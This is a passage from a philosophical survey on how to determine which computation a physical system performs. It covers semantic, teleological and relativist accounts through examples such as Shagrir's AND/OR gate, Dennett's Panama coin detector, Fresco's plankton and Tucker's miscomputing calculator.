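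However, Shagrir says that no naturalistic theory of mental content is fully satisfactory yet. A philosopher who wants to explain the mind by computation and accepts the semantic view needs such a theory first, whereas Piccinini can say which computation a brain performs without one. Shagrir doubts that this is much of a disadvantage, because many cognitive scientists already describe computation in semantic terms and don't seem to be trying to explain meaning away.

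### Computation that represents nothing

Rescorla offers a vending machine as a counterexample to the slogan. It takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, has three internal states, and gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents in change. We could say that one of its states represents that the customer still owes five cents. But Rescorla thinks the machine implements its automaton whether or not we say so, because its states only have to change in the right way.

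Shagrir agrees that the vending machine implements an automaton but denies that it computes. He argues that virtually every physical system implements some automaton of this sort, so if implementation were enough, stomachs and rocks would compute too. On his view, the vending machine would compute only if we treated its states as representations.

This is hard to accept, because the machine keeps track of the money it has received and gives the right change, which is much of what a shop's till does. If the till computes and the vending machine doesn't, the difference lies only in how people regard them. Shagrir is right that we need some way to exclude rocks, but the mechanistic and robust mapping accounts offer ways to do so without excluding vending machines.

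Piccinini supports the same objection with computability theory, which describes Turing machines as computing functions from strings to strings without having to specify what the strings mean. Shagrir replies that a theory can leave out a feature that its subject matter must have. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures how much information a channel can carry without considering what the messages mean, but it doesn't follow that we can identify a message's information without considering its meaning. Shagrir's reply shows that Piccinini's conclusion doesn't follow from the practice of computability theorists alone, but it doesn't show that strings need meanings. The machine that adds a 0 to the end of a string seems to do something definite before anyone chooses a notation.

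These examples count more against the slogan than against the semantic view. Someone could agree with Burge that content, where there is any, helps determine which computation a system performs, and use a different criterion for vending machines.

### One gate and two robot arms

Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) defends nearly the opposite position. In *Deflating Mental Representations* (2026), Christopher Hill describes it as a challenge to the dominant view that the mind works with representations, though Hill was not persuaded by its main claims. Egan thinks computational structures are real, but their worldly content is a "gloss", a commentary on the theory rather than part of it. Shagrir objects that if worldly content helps to determine which function a system computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

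His example is a gate, S, which, like the mirror gate, has a high output when at least one input is high. Its inputs come from touch sensors on the left and right sides of a robot's grasping surface, and its output controls the robot's arm. In the first wiring, a touched sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. In the second, a touched sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm.

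| Left side | Right side | First wiring | Arm | Second wiring | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| touched | touched | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |
| touched | untouched | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| untouched | touched | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| untouched | untouched | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |

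We would naturally explain the first arm by saying that S computes OR, since the arm moves when something touches its left or right side. We would explain the second by saying that S computes AND. Yet S is the same gate in both. Shagrir says the difference lies in what its voltages represent, with a high input representing pressure in the first wiring and a low input representing it in the second.

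In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan replies that causal facts make the difference. How S responds to a given voltage depends on its internal organisation, and which voltages it receives depends on its connections to the sensors. These facts may make it convenient to say that the voltages represent pressure, but they explain the arm's behaviour whether or not we say so. She says that S's computational description is fully determinate once we specify how S behaves under different voltages.

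Egan is right that we can explain what the arm does without the notion of representation. Anyone who knew how S responds to voltages, what each sensor sends and which output moves the arm could work out every row of the table. But S responds to voltages in the same way in both wirings, and those responses fit both OR and AND. So we can't tell which function S computes, even from a full description of how it responds to voltages.

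Egan could instead rely on the sensors and the arm, which do differ between the wirings. Her criterion would then be wide, and moving S from one robot to the other would change S's function without changing anything inside it. She could also say that the whole robot does the computing, so that the two robots differ internally. Even then, the first robot computes OR only if touch and movement count as 1. If "untouched" and "still" count as 1 instead, the same causal facts make it compute AND, because its arm stays still exactly when the left and right sides are both untouched.

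Shagrir's appeal to content faces the same difficulty. In the first wiring, a low output represents the absence of pressure on both sides, so we can describe S as working out whether the surface is clear on the left and clear on the right. To get OR from the contents, we also have to treat the presence of pressure as true and its absence as false. This choice is natural, but what the voltages represent doesn't require it. Egan's reply therefore undermines the claim that we need content to explain the arm, but it doesn't show that causal facts determine whether S computes OR or AND. Egan also doesn't discuss the three-level gate, where we have to decide which voltages count as the same.

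### Whether content can be a cause

When a person who believes there is coffee in a cup reaches for it, the content of the belief seems to affect what they do. But if the brain produces behaviour by computing, and computation is insensitive to content, that content may appear to do nothing. Rescorla's *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012) responds by rejecting the widespread picture of digital computation as the formal manipulation of syntax. It defends the causal relevance of content with an interventionist theory, on which, roughly, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second.

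Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept the premise that computation is insensitive to content, but argue that content can still be causally relevant because one physical state can realise several formal structures. One way to develop this idea is to say that content helps determine which of those structures explains the behaviour. This version would depend on something like the last premise of the master argument.

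The robot arms show why that step is difficult. The two arms move differently, but they differ in their wiring as well as in what their voltages represent. To test whether content matters by itself, we would have to change what the voltages represent without changing the wiring, and the arm would then move exactly as before. Harbecke and Shagrir could answer that content is a cause at a higher level, where we explain why somebody reached for the cup and not why a particular muscle contracted. Whether this answer succeeds depends on how higher-level causes relate to physical ones, and Harbecke and Shagrir remain neutral about that.

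## Identity by what the system is for

Gate S is there to make the arm respond to a touch on either side in the first of Shagrir's two robots, and to a touch on both sides in the second. According to the teleological view, S computes OR in the first robot and AND in the second because of this difference in purpose. More generally, a system computes a mathematical function if computing it is one of the system's purposes.

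What a thing is for can differ from what it does. A heart pumps blood and makes thumping noises, but it isn't for making noises. A heart that pumps at random intervals is malfunctioning. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, contrasts such cases with the water cycle, which works differently when the oceans warm but doesn't malfunction, because it has no function to fail at.

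Piccinini and Coelho Mollo use purposes mainly to decide whether a system computes at all. On their accounts, a calculator computes and a storm doesn't, partly because only the calculator has the purpose of processing digits by a rule. But Coelho Mollo denies that purposes determine whether a gate computes AND or OR, because he thinks the gate's functional profile already fixes its computation. The teleological view of identity needs a stronger claim, and Fresco defends it: purposes also determine which computation a system performs.

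### Designers, users and natural selection

A pocket calculator is for arithmetic because people designed it for that. A brick can be for holding a door open because somebody uses it that way, whatever its manufacturer intended. Nobody designed the heart, so its purpose must come from elsewhere, and the usual answer is natural selection.

Philosophers explain natural purposes in two main ways. On selected-effects theories, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass hearts on to their offspring. On goal-based theories, hearts are for pumping because pumping contributes to goals such as survival and reproduction, whatever the history of hearts.

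Coelho Mollo raises a problem for the view that a system's purpose can be to compute. Purposes seem tied to particular materials, since hearts have theirs because of what muscle can do to blood, but very different materials can carry out the same computation. For artefacts, he answers that designers start from a blueprint of logic gates and memory stores that leaves the materials open, then look for materials that fit it. Brains have no blueprint, and he thinks a similar answer works for them only if we accept some version of functionalism, on which a mental process depends on how its parts affect one another and not on their material.

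### Positive and negative logic

Electronic engineers call it positive logic when a gate's more positive voltage means 1, and negative logic when the more negative voltage does, as O'Reilly's *Positive Logic, Negative Logic and Logic Circuit Conversion* explains.

Texas Instruments' *SN74LV00A* (1997) is the data sheet for a chip with four identical gates, which the company calls "positive-NAND" gates. Each gives a low output when both inputs are high and a high output otherwise. In positive logic, where high voltage stands for 1, this is NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. In negative logic, where low voltage stands for 1, the same gate computes NOR, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. The data sheet's table of inputs and outputs lists only high and low voltages, so it fits both operations, but the word "positive" in the name specifies which one is meant.

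Other makers have used the opposite convention. *Digital Concepts* (Sheppard, 1968), a handbook from the instrument maker Tektronix, explains circuits in negative logic throughout because the company had explained most of its earlier digital instruments that way. Sheppard adds that this doesn't mean Tektronix had made negative logic its standard.

Suppose an engineer puts the Texas Instruments chip into an instrument that uses negative logic. The chip's maker calls each gate a NAND gate and the engineer calls it a NOR gate, but they needn't disagree about its purpose. The maker probably wants the gate to respond to voltages in a certain way and to be useful in whatever circuits customers build, and that purpose doesn't favour NAND over NOR. The engineer has a more specific purpose, such as lighting a lamp when neither of two signals is present. Engineers often choose the symbol for a gate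 by what the gate does in the larger machine. On the teleological view, the gate computes NOR in this instrument, while an identical gate in a warehouse doesn't yet compute either function.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a device for accepting quarters in an American soft-drink machine. The device enters a certain state and accepts the coin when someone inserts either a quarter or a good enough slug (a fake coin). Nothing in the mechanism makes accepting the slug a mistake. Dennett says the device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers, builders, owners and users intend it to detect quarters.

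Someone then installs the device in Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't distinguish quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. The device responds to coins exactly as before, but in Panama American quarters count as slugs.

According to Dennett, if the local drinks company chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already accepted correctly, even if nobody has reset its counter, which records more than 1.4 million American coins. If the device arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and the device becomes a quarter-balboa detector once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

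Dennett is discussing what the accepting state means, which leaves open whether the computation changes too. If the inputs are coins, the computation changes, because the device was supposed to accept quarters and reject quarter-balboas, and in Panama it is supposed to do the reverse. But if the inputs are measurements of a coin's weight, thickness, diameter and metal, the device performs the same test in both countries. The second description seems better for explaining how the device works, since the device needs no adjustment when it is moved. On that description, moving it is like using Fodor's chess program to simulate a war, which changes the purpose but not the computation. A new purpose changes the computation only if it changes which physical states count as the same or what they stand for, or if we count things outside the device as its inputs.

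Dennett gives the user priority over the designer, which is reasonable when a device has changed hands. Other conflicts are harder to settle. Suppose one of the Texas Instruments gates feeds two instruments, one using positive logic and the other negative. Both uses are genuine and neither came first. The teleological view implies that the gate computes NAND for one instrument and NOR for the other. Dennett would deny that it must really compute just one of them, because when more than one account of a thing's purpose has good support, no further fact settles which is right.

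Coelho Mollo argues in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that purposes are still objective when they depend on designers' and users' intentions, because it is a matter of fact which intentions people had. He is right, so what the gate computes can depend on its purpose without depending on who is looking at it. A visitor who decides to read the gate as computing XOR doesn't change what either instrument's owner uses it for. But the designer's and user's intentions can differ and both be matters of fact, so objectivity doesn't tell us whose intention counts. When they differ, we have to say whose purpose we mean when we say what the gate computes.

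### How far the surroundings reach

A brain doesn't get its purposes from the intentions of a designer or user, so the teleological view needs purposes that exist in nature. Dewhurst and the philosopher Paul Schweizer doubt that such purposes are objective, and think we ascribe them for our own convenience. Coelho Mollo replies that purposes help explain things in biology, and that tracing them to causes and histories explains them without showing that they are unreal. He admits that this is not a full defence. The dispute matters because if purposes existed only in the minds of interpreters, we couldn't use them to explain how interpreters think.

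Piccinini accepts natural purposes and thinks that a system's immediate surroundings can help show which computation it performs. The relevant surroundings extend only to the forces on a trackpad and the output of a screen or printer for a computer, and to the sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a nervous system. If gate G drives an arm that moves only when both inputs are high, Piccinini can say that G computes AND without asking what the arm is reaching for.

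In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco and colleagues argue that such surroundings can't determine what the three-level gate computes. They connect the gate to an arm that turns less than 45 degrees when the output is low, 45 to 90 degrees when it is medium, and more than 90 degrees when it is high. The gate computes AND if only the largest turn counts as movement, and OR if the medium turn also counts. The voltages and turns are the same under both descriptions, so nobody could choose between them by watching the gate and the arm.

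Piccinini answers that a computing system usually performs its "maximal task", which uses all the inputs and outputs that affect how it works. The gate would then compute the three-valued function. He points out that a machine with unused capacities is needlessly expensive to build. Fresco and colleagues reply that engineers build such machines anyway. The arithmetic unit of a processor, for example, has extra inputs that select its operation, so it often doesn't perform its maximal task. Natural selection doesn't guarantee efficient designs either.

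These examples show that Piccinini's rule has exceptions, but not that the gate and its arm are one of them. Fresco and colleagues say only that we may need to look further from the gate to find out whether it computes AND or OR. Suppose the arm has to knock over a bottle. If it reaches the bottle at 45 degrees, a medium turn works as well as a large one, and OR explains when the arm succeeds. If the bottle stands at 90 degrees, only a large turn works, and AND explains it. The bottle's position is outside the surroundings that Piccinini allows us to consider.

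Fresco had already proposed looking outside a system to determine what it computes in his earlier paper on individuation. He imagines that the hopping mouse and the golden hamster share a brain part that receives one signal for hunger, from the hormone orexin, and another for visible food, and can send a command to look for food. The mouse gains enough energy from foraging only when it is hungry and sees food, so its part computes AND. The hamster hoards food in its cheek pouches and forages when it has either signal, so its part computes OR.

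This example's weakness is that the two animals behave differently in the same situation. When they are hungry and see no food, the hamster sets out and the mouse stays put. Something inside them must differ, perhaps how strong a signal their motor systems need to respond. That internal difference might determine which function each part computes, without appeal to seeds or natural selection.

### Plankton in two situations

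A later example avoids this problem, because the animal responds to light in the same way throughout. Fresco and colleagues imagine a kind of plankton with two light receptors that each distinguish between no light, dim light and bright light. The animal drifts when neither receptor detects light, swims upwards when both detect bright light, and swims sideways in every other case. The order of the receptors makes no difference. The table gives two ways of describing this behaviour with only two values. In the third column only swimming upwards counts as 1, while in the fourth any swimming does.

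| Light at the two receptors | Movement | Dim grouped with none | Dim grouped with bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, none | drifts | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| none, dim | sideways | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| dim, dim | sideways | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| none, bright | sideways | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| dim, bright | sideways | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| bright, bright | upwards | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

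The third column is AND and the fourth is OR, as with the three-level gate. When the animal is seeking food near the surface, its success depends on whether it swims upwards, so Fresco and colleagues say that it computes AND. When it is avoiding competition from many of its own kind nearby, its success depends on whether it moves away at all, so they say that it computes OR. The receptors and fins work in the same way in both situations, but natural selection preserved the behaviour for a different distant effect in each.

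Fresco and colleagues start with the system itself, then consider its immediate surroundings, and appeal to distant effects only if they still can't tell which function it computes. Some philosophers, such as Justin Garson, would object that a trait's purpose is only its most immediate effect. Fresco and colleagues answer that biologists routinely recognise chains of purposes. The pancreas is for releasing insulin and also for regulating blood sugar, and the regulation helps explain why animals have a pancreas.

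Another objection is that something inside the animal may settle which function its visual system computes. Suppose the visual system sends its output to another internal part. If that part responds to any output stronger than the one for drifting, it uses the visual system as an OR gate. If it responds only to the output for swimming upwards, it uses the system as an AND gate. We then don't need to mention food or competitors. Fresco and colleagues agree that we should stop there if we can, but we may also be unable to tell which function the second part computes. For example, it may fit both XOR and its dual, which gives 1 when its inputs are the same. They also allow an animal to have two internal parts that use the visual system in different ways at the same time, so that the system works as two gates at once.

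The plankton example shows that distant effects can give a reason to group physical states one way rather than another. It is less clear that the effect on feeding is a reason to choose AND. Fresco and colleagues describe the sideways swimming as part of random exploration, whereas a drifting animal is idle. If exploring helps the animal find food, then drifting, swimming sideways and swimming upwards each contribute differently to feeding, and the three-valued function explains the search better than AND does.

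A plankton that swims upwards in a crowd may serve both purposes at once, by finding food and leaving its competitors behind. Fresco and colleagues accept that one system can compute two functions, and they suggest that evolution might first preserve the behaviour for finding food and later for avoiding competition as well, with no change in the animal's body. On their view, therefore, what a system computes can differ from one purpose to another. They also note that settling how to group the states still leaves open which group means 1.

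### Copies without a history

If a system's purpose depends on its past, two physically identical systems can perform different computations. Shagrir put a case of this kind to Fresco and colleagues. In one plankton, two internal parts have evolved, one that uses the visual system to compute AND and one that uses it to compute OR. In another, only the AND part has evolved, but an exact copy of the OR part appears by chance. The two animals are then physically identical, but on the account that Fresco and colleagues defend, the first animal's visual system has the purpose of computing both functions, while the second's has the purpose of computing only AND.

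They accept this result and add that the second animal's visual system could gradually acquire the purpose of computing OR if the new part keeps using it in a way that improves the animal's chances of survival or reproduction. Dennett says something similar about a coin detector that reaches Panama by accident, though a drinks company can give a device a new purpose much faster by adopting it.

Many people will find it hard to believe that the copy makes no difference at first. The second animal responds to light in the same way as the first, and for the same physical reasons, so a single account of how both animals move today seems to leave nothing out. A goal-based theory may avoid the problem, because it depends on what a part contributes to survival and not on where the part came from. Fresco and colleagues prefer a theory based on selection because they want purposes to explain why a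 trait exists, and an accidental benefit can't explain that. This is a good reason to care about history when we ask why plankton have visual systems, but a weaker reason to let history decide what a particular visual system is computing now.

Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker raised a related problem about animals that move to a new place. Suppose half of a plankton population reaches another continent. The internal part that used the visual system's output still helps the animals there, but it no longer uses that output. Fresco and colleagues say the visual system still has the purpose of computing AND but no longer actually computes it, because nothing uses the result. They conclude that there is no actual computation outside a context that gives it a purpose.

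This seems too strong, since we would normally say a calculator has added two numbers even if nobody looks at the display. But the calculator was built for people to read, so a defender could say that a system needs only to belong to a practice or way of life in which its results are normally useful. The migrated plankton would be a borderline case, because their visual systems come from such a way of life but are no longer part of it.

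Transplanting a part from one animal to another raises the same question as giving a calculator to a new owner. Fresco imagines surgeons swapping the food-seeking parts of a mouse and a hamster. If evolutionary history alone fixes a part's purpose, the mouse's part is still for computing AND after it enters the hamster. But he notes that selection can also occur within a lifetime, as when trial and error preserves some neural connections because of what they do. On that broader theory, the part can acquire a new purpose in the hamster, much as the coin detector did in Panama. The function it computes would then depend on how the hamster comes to use it.

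### Whether distant purposes are content

Purposes that involve food and competitors may seem no different from content about the world. Many philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of content accept some form of teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents partly by what it is for. If the plankton's visual system is for finding food, perhaps its states already represent food, and the teleological view would then be a version of the semantic view.

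Fresco and colleagues reply that purposes alone are not enough for representation. Wings and legs have purposes that depend on an animal's surroundings, but they don't represent anything. Most versions of teleosemantics therefore add a condition. Kim Sterelny, for example, requires an animal to track the same thing through several different cues. Others require perception to stay constant when lighting and distance change, or require one part of the system to send signals that another part uses. The plankton can meet the teleological view's condition without meeting any of these added conditions.

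How much this reply achieves depends on which theory of content is right. Fresco concedes that on a sufficiently liberal theory, the rodents' food-seeking part would represent food as well as have the purpose of finding it. His rodent example also comes closer to content than the plankton example, because he says the part's input is the seed itself and not just the light that reaches the eye. Something that looks like a seed could produce the same activity in the eye, and we would naturally say the animal had mistaken it for a seed.

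Dennett's frog example shows how hard it can be to specify such an input. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed towards it. The signal from its eye is wrong if it is for detecting flies, but right if it is for detecting small dark moving things, in which case the mistake comes later. Dennett thinks we should choose between such descriptions by asking what makes good sense of the animal's design, and that if that doesn't settle the choice, nothing else does. A theory that counts distant objects as inputs therefore shares this difficulty with theories of content.

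In the plankton example, we can group dim light with darkness if we know only that they make the same difference to finding food. We don't have to know that any state of the animal stands for food. A purpose can therefore sort physical states into types even when those states have no content. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their account of the plankton and still hold the semantic view, but that person would need a different argument for thinking that computation requires content.

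Keeping purpose and content apart also helps avoid circularity. In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo suggests explaining computation by purposes first, and then using computation to help explain representation. A defender of distant purposes can follow this order, provided we can describe purposes such as reaching food or escaping competitors without saying what the animal takes its surroundings to be.

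## The view that a system computes everything it can be read as computing

Several philosophers think we should stop looking for the one function that gate G computes. They disagree about what to do instead, and not all of them accept that a system computes everything anyone can read it as computing.

### No fact about which function

In their paper on gate G, Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes. More measurements would not settle which function G computes, because we already have the whole table of its voltages.

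Fresco and colleagues illustrate the difference with the locust's escape neuron. Experiments support the hypothesis that it multiplies two signals, one for an object's apparent size and one for its speed, by converting them into something like logarithms, adding them where they meet, and then reversing the conversion. This was a discovery about the neuron as a whole, but Fresco and colleagues think the place where the signals meet still has no single function, since we can describe it as either adding or multiplying. The rest of the neuron "taps off" the multiplication, but other connections could tap off addition from the same place, even at the same time.

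Piccinini uses a system's immediate surroundings to determine which computation it performs. Fresco and colleagues argue that the surroundings only select a function for some use, and that the other function remains available. The surroundings may be indeterminate too, so researchers may only be able to say what one part computes relative to what its neighbours compute.

Someone could avoid the choice by saying that G computes either AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues grant that this description predicts the gate's behaviour, but they think a neuroscientist who settled for it would give up too early and miss the surrounding parts that make one function matter more. They also think indeterminacy may be useful to a brain with limited resources, because a single structure could serve several purposes, each drawing on a different function. They speculate, without offering evidence, that this may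 happen widely in the brain. Even if they are right, there could still be a fact about what each structure computes. Dewhurst could say that the structure always performs the same computation and that other parts use its outputs in different ways.

Copeland and Shagrir devote two chapters of their book to philosophers who deny indeterminacy, whom they divide into "internalists" and "robust implementers". Dewhurst seems to belong to the first group, and Anderson and Piccinini to the second.

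### A pack of cards

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, accepts that every sufficiently complex physical system implements every abstract computation, but denies that this makes computational descriptions trivial. He compares them to counting, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for the number, they can't answer until they know whether you mean cards or packs, because the pile is 52 cards but one pack. Once you have asked about cards, 52 is right and 51 is wrong, even though you could have asked about something else.

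On this view, implementation relates a physical system, an abstract computation and a labelling scheme, which supplies both a grouping and an interpretation. Relative to the scheme on which high voltage means 1, gate G computes AND, not OR. Fresco and colleagues think the question "which function does G compute?" has no answer. Curtis-Trudel thinks the question is incomplete, like "how many?", and has a definite answer once we specify a labelling scheme.

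People can have good reasons for choosing a scheme. Engineers build modern chips to have two stable states, one near 0 volts and the other around 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group voltages that way. The choice between positive and negative logic is largely a convention. For a brain, a scheme has to fit the animal's behaviour and what we know about its neurons, and convenience may decide the rest. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general rule for choosing schemes, because philosophers have no such rule for choosing scientific descriptions in general.

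### Different criteria for different explanations

The philosopher Jonny Lee has defended pluralism, the view that different explanations call for different criteria of computational identity. Pluralism goes further than relativism because it holds that several schemes are equally legitimate. If identity were relative to a scheme but only one scheme were legitimate, we could still expect a single answer to the question of which computation a system performs.

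Curtis-Trudel argued for pluralism in his earlier talk, using an example from processor design. Many processors use pipelining, meaning they start one instruction before finishing the last. To explain how many instructions such a processor completes per second, we should classify instructions by how many clock cycles they take, regardless of whether they add or multiply. But we need to distinguish adding from multiplying to explain why a till gives the right total. So the mechanistic and semantic views may answer different questions about the same machine.

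This is plausible for processors, where engineers have many different things to explain. It helps less when two criteria give different answers to the same question. In Shagrir's apples-and-oranges example, a pluralist can say that OR explains the sorting and AND explains the arm. But anyone asking which function explains the sorting still needs an argument for choosing between the criteria.

### A standard that we apply

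Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, takes a less realist position. He points out that we can describe an old spring-driven clock as a collection of particles, a crude thermometer (because its molecules move faster in a warm room), a timekeeper or a doorstop. None of these descriptions is privileged, and he thinks the same is true of computational descriptions. We take a "computational stance" towards a desktop computer because this greatly improves our predictions of what it will do, as we would expect, since people built it to compute. We could take the same stance towards a stone, but we would gain very little. On his view, there is no deeper fact about whether either of them implements a given computation.

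Schweizer also thinks that a computational description is a norm. When we describe a machine as adding, we hold it to a standard we set, while the machine just follows the laws of physics. Curtis-Trudel, by contrast, leaves open whether some labelling schemes match real divisions in nature.

Schweizer argues against Chalmers's requirement that physical states cause one another in the way the automaton's rules specify. If you carry out a Turing machine's instructions by hand, redrawing the tape at each step until 01100 has become 01110, none of your drawings causes the next one. But anyone who knows the rules can see that the sequence is correct without knowing what went on in your head, so Schweizer concludes that the drawings implement the computation.

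Chalmers could reply that the drawings are only part of the system. You look at each one before making the next, so if the tape had started with three 1s instead of two, you would have drawn something different. Schweizer answers that we have no reason to expect the causes inside a person to mirror the machine's rules. But he then has to treat a record of a computation as another run of it, and he does say that the sequence printed in his paper is a physical implementation. We normally distinguish working out a sum from photocopying the working, and the obvious difference is that the photocopier would have copied any mistake too.

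### Why these views don't make everything trivial

Fresco and colleagues can hold that G computes both AND and OR without accepting that it computes every other function. They can answer that only the labels are open to choice, because the list of G's physical inputs and outputs can be tested with a voltmeter. Given that list, there are just two consistent ways to use the labels 0 and 1, and neither gives XOR.

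This works well for G because its list contains only two kinds of voltage. If the list treated every physical state as distinct, as Putnam did with the rock, we could label the states to fit an enormous range of functions. Fresco and colleagues allow one system to have several lists, some more fine-grained than others. So they also need to say that the right level of detail is part of the hypothesis, which is harder to check with a voltmeter. For noisy systems such as brains, they accept Dennett's point that even what counts as an input may be unsettled.

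Curtis-Trudel places no limit on what a system implements. He points out that Putnam needed a new labelling scheme for each automaton, so the rock doesn't implement all of them under any single scheme. If a robot crossing an obstacle course implements every pathfinding algorithm, we can't use that fact to predict its route. Relative to a particular scheme, though, it implements a particular algorithm, so we can use that algorithm to predict the route and check whether the robot takes it. Someone can always invent a scheme afterwards that fits whatever the robot did. Curtis-Trudel compares this to drawing a complicated curve through every point on a graph, and says we should prefer schemes that also succeed in new situations.

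Curtis-Trudel goes too far in saying that we can make accurate predictions even about the rock, for example that it will be in state A next because it is now in state B. We would have to know which physical states the rock was going to pass through before we could write down Putnam's labelling, so the labelling can't help us predict them. However, he also says that describing a rock this way gives no scientific insight, and this is enough for his argument.

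His view has a bigger problem with comparing different kinds of system. Suppose the best schemes for computer chips group states by voltage, the best schemes for brains group them partly by chemistry, and neither kind of scheme applies to the other kind of system. Then neither system computes relative to the other's schemes. Curtis-Trudel accepts this, and says that scientists who use different schemes should make clear which ones they mean. But to say that a brain and a chip perform the same computation, we need a scheme that covers both, or a rule for matching one scheme with another. Defenders of mechanistic accounts, such as Fresco and Miłkowski, at least try to supply such a rule.

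The idea that computation depends on a mapping also has supporters outside philosophy. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2026) define the computation a physical system performs by maps between how the system changes and how an abstract machine changes.

### A calculator that answers 5

Suppose a calculator gives the right total for every sum except 2 + 2, for which it displays 5. Its answers exactly match a function that is the same as addition except that it pairs 2 and 2 with 5. If a system computes any function that fits its behaviour, the calculator computes this one and has never made a mistake.

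We can't make the calculator a correct adder by reading its numerals differently, because it shows 5 for both 2 + 2 and 2 + 3, which can't be equal if 2 and 3 stand for different numbers. Putnam lets us group states freely, so we could count the same-looking display as 4 on one occasion and 5 on another. Fresco and colleagues can rule that out because they keep the list of physical outputs fixed. But that list doesn't establish that the calculator ought to compute addition.

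In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker distinguishes miscomputing from breaking down. A calculator with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it doesn't compute at all. In the case that interests Tucker most, a system miscomputes when it computes one function but should have computed another. So a theory of miscomputation has to explain both what a system is computing and what it should be computing.

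Purpose is the obvious basis for saying what the calculator should compute, but purpose alone can't determine what it actually computes. Tucker imagines three devices of the same kind, each meant to output 5 volts or less for a certain input. The first does so, the second outputs 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it outputs nothing. If purpose alone determined what a device computes, all three would be computing the same function, and the faulty calculator would be adding because it is meant to add.

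In a comment on Tucker's paper, Piccinini agrees that this would be absurd and gives purpose a more limited role. On his wide account, a device's purpose determines how we should group its physical states, and what the device does with those groups determines which function it actually computes. The calculator's purpose determines which display patterns count as 4 and which as 5. The calculator has miscomputed because it displays a 5 instead of a 4.

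Tucker replies that this counts too many things as miscomputing. Suppose damage leaves a device's output stuck at 3 volts whatever its inputs. If 3 volts normally counts as 0, Piccinini's account implies that the device has computed a string of 0s from its inputs. Tucker thinks it isn't computing anything, because the inputs make no difference. Piccinini could avoid this result by requiring the outputs to depend on the inputs in some regular way, which is close to how he already defines a processor. Tucker anticipates such repairs and says they only make the account more complicated than his own.

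### Narrow computations, outside standards

Tucker's own account is individualist, meaning that only facts inside a system determine what it computes. What it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions or an animal's evolutionary history. The faulty calculator computes the odd function because of how its circuits work, and it miscomputes because its makers wanted it to add. A brain injury could likewise change what a brain region computes without changing what it should compute.

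Piccinini asks how Tucker can group physical states without appealing to purpose. Tucker answers that two voltages count as the same digit if the device's outputs don't depend on the difference between them. On this answer, a part can have more digits than the machine it belongs to. Suppose a three-level gate feeds a second component that treats low and middle voltages alike. The pair works as an AND gate, but on Tucker's view the first gate still computes a three-valued function. Piccinini thinks the larger system limits which voltage differences count. Tucker also regards AND and OR as two notations for the one computation that a gate like G performs.

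The grouping matters when we want to know whether a gate has made a mistake. Suppose gate G develops a fault and gives a high output when only one input is high. If high means 1, it has given 1 where AND requires 0. If low means 1, it has given 0 where OR requires 1. So people who label G differently can still agree on when it went wrong.

Whether a three-level gate's output is a mistake may depend on how we group the levels. Suppose the gate gives a high output instead of a middle one when one input is high and the other is middle. If we group middle with low, the gate has taken 1 and 0 to 1, which is a mistake for an AND gate. If we group middle with high, it has taken 1 and 1 to 1, which is correct for an OR gate.

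This example favours Piccinini's account over Tucker's. In a machine that uses the gate for OR, the fault doesn't interfere with anything the machine is for, so Piccinini can say that the gate still computes correctly. Tucker holds that a system should have the same internal structure as properly functioning systems of its kind. The faulty gate's structure is different, so Tucker would probably have to say that it miscomputes. But Tucker can more easily explain what the gate is doing before anyone has given it a use.

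### What a relativist can answer

Curtis-Trudel can reply that we should choose the scheme before we look at the calculator's answers. The calculator's owner reads the numerals in the usual way and wants totals. On that reading, the calculator can fail to solve the owner's problem, and it does fail for 2 + 2. Devising another scheme on which it adds correctly would not change that.

From the scheme alone, however, we learn only that the calculator computes the odd function. To call the 5 a mistake, a relativist also has to say which function the calculator should compute, which the owner's problem determines. Relativists can therefore take the standard from purpose, as Tucker does, without letting purpose determine what the calculator computes. Schweizer doesn't need purpose to supply a standard, because on his view describing the calculator as an adder already means holding it to the rules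 of addition.

Mistakes that nobody is around to judge are harder to explain. A squirrel that misjudges the distance to a branch will fall whether or not any scientist has described its brain. Schweizer can say that the fall is a physical fact, and that we add the idea of a computational mistake when we choose to describe the brain as working out distances. This is consistent, but it makes the mistake, unlike the fall, depend on how we describe the brain.

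A relativist could instead judge mistakes by what the squirrel needs to survive. What counts as a mistake would then no longer depend on an observer, but the view would be closer to Piccinini's. Coelho Mollo argues more generally that views which make computation depend on a perspective either collapse into views that don't or are implausible. This objection is stronger against Schweizer than against Curtis-Trudel, who can accept that the squirrel's needs are objective and still deny that they single out one computation. The brain would implement many functions under many schemes, and the squirrel's needs would explain why getting one of them wrong is a failure.

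## Whether AND and OR are one computation or two

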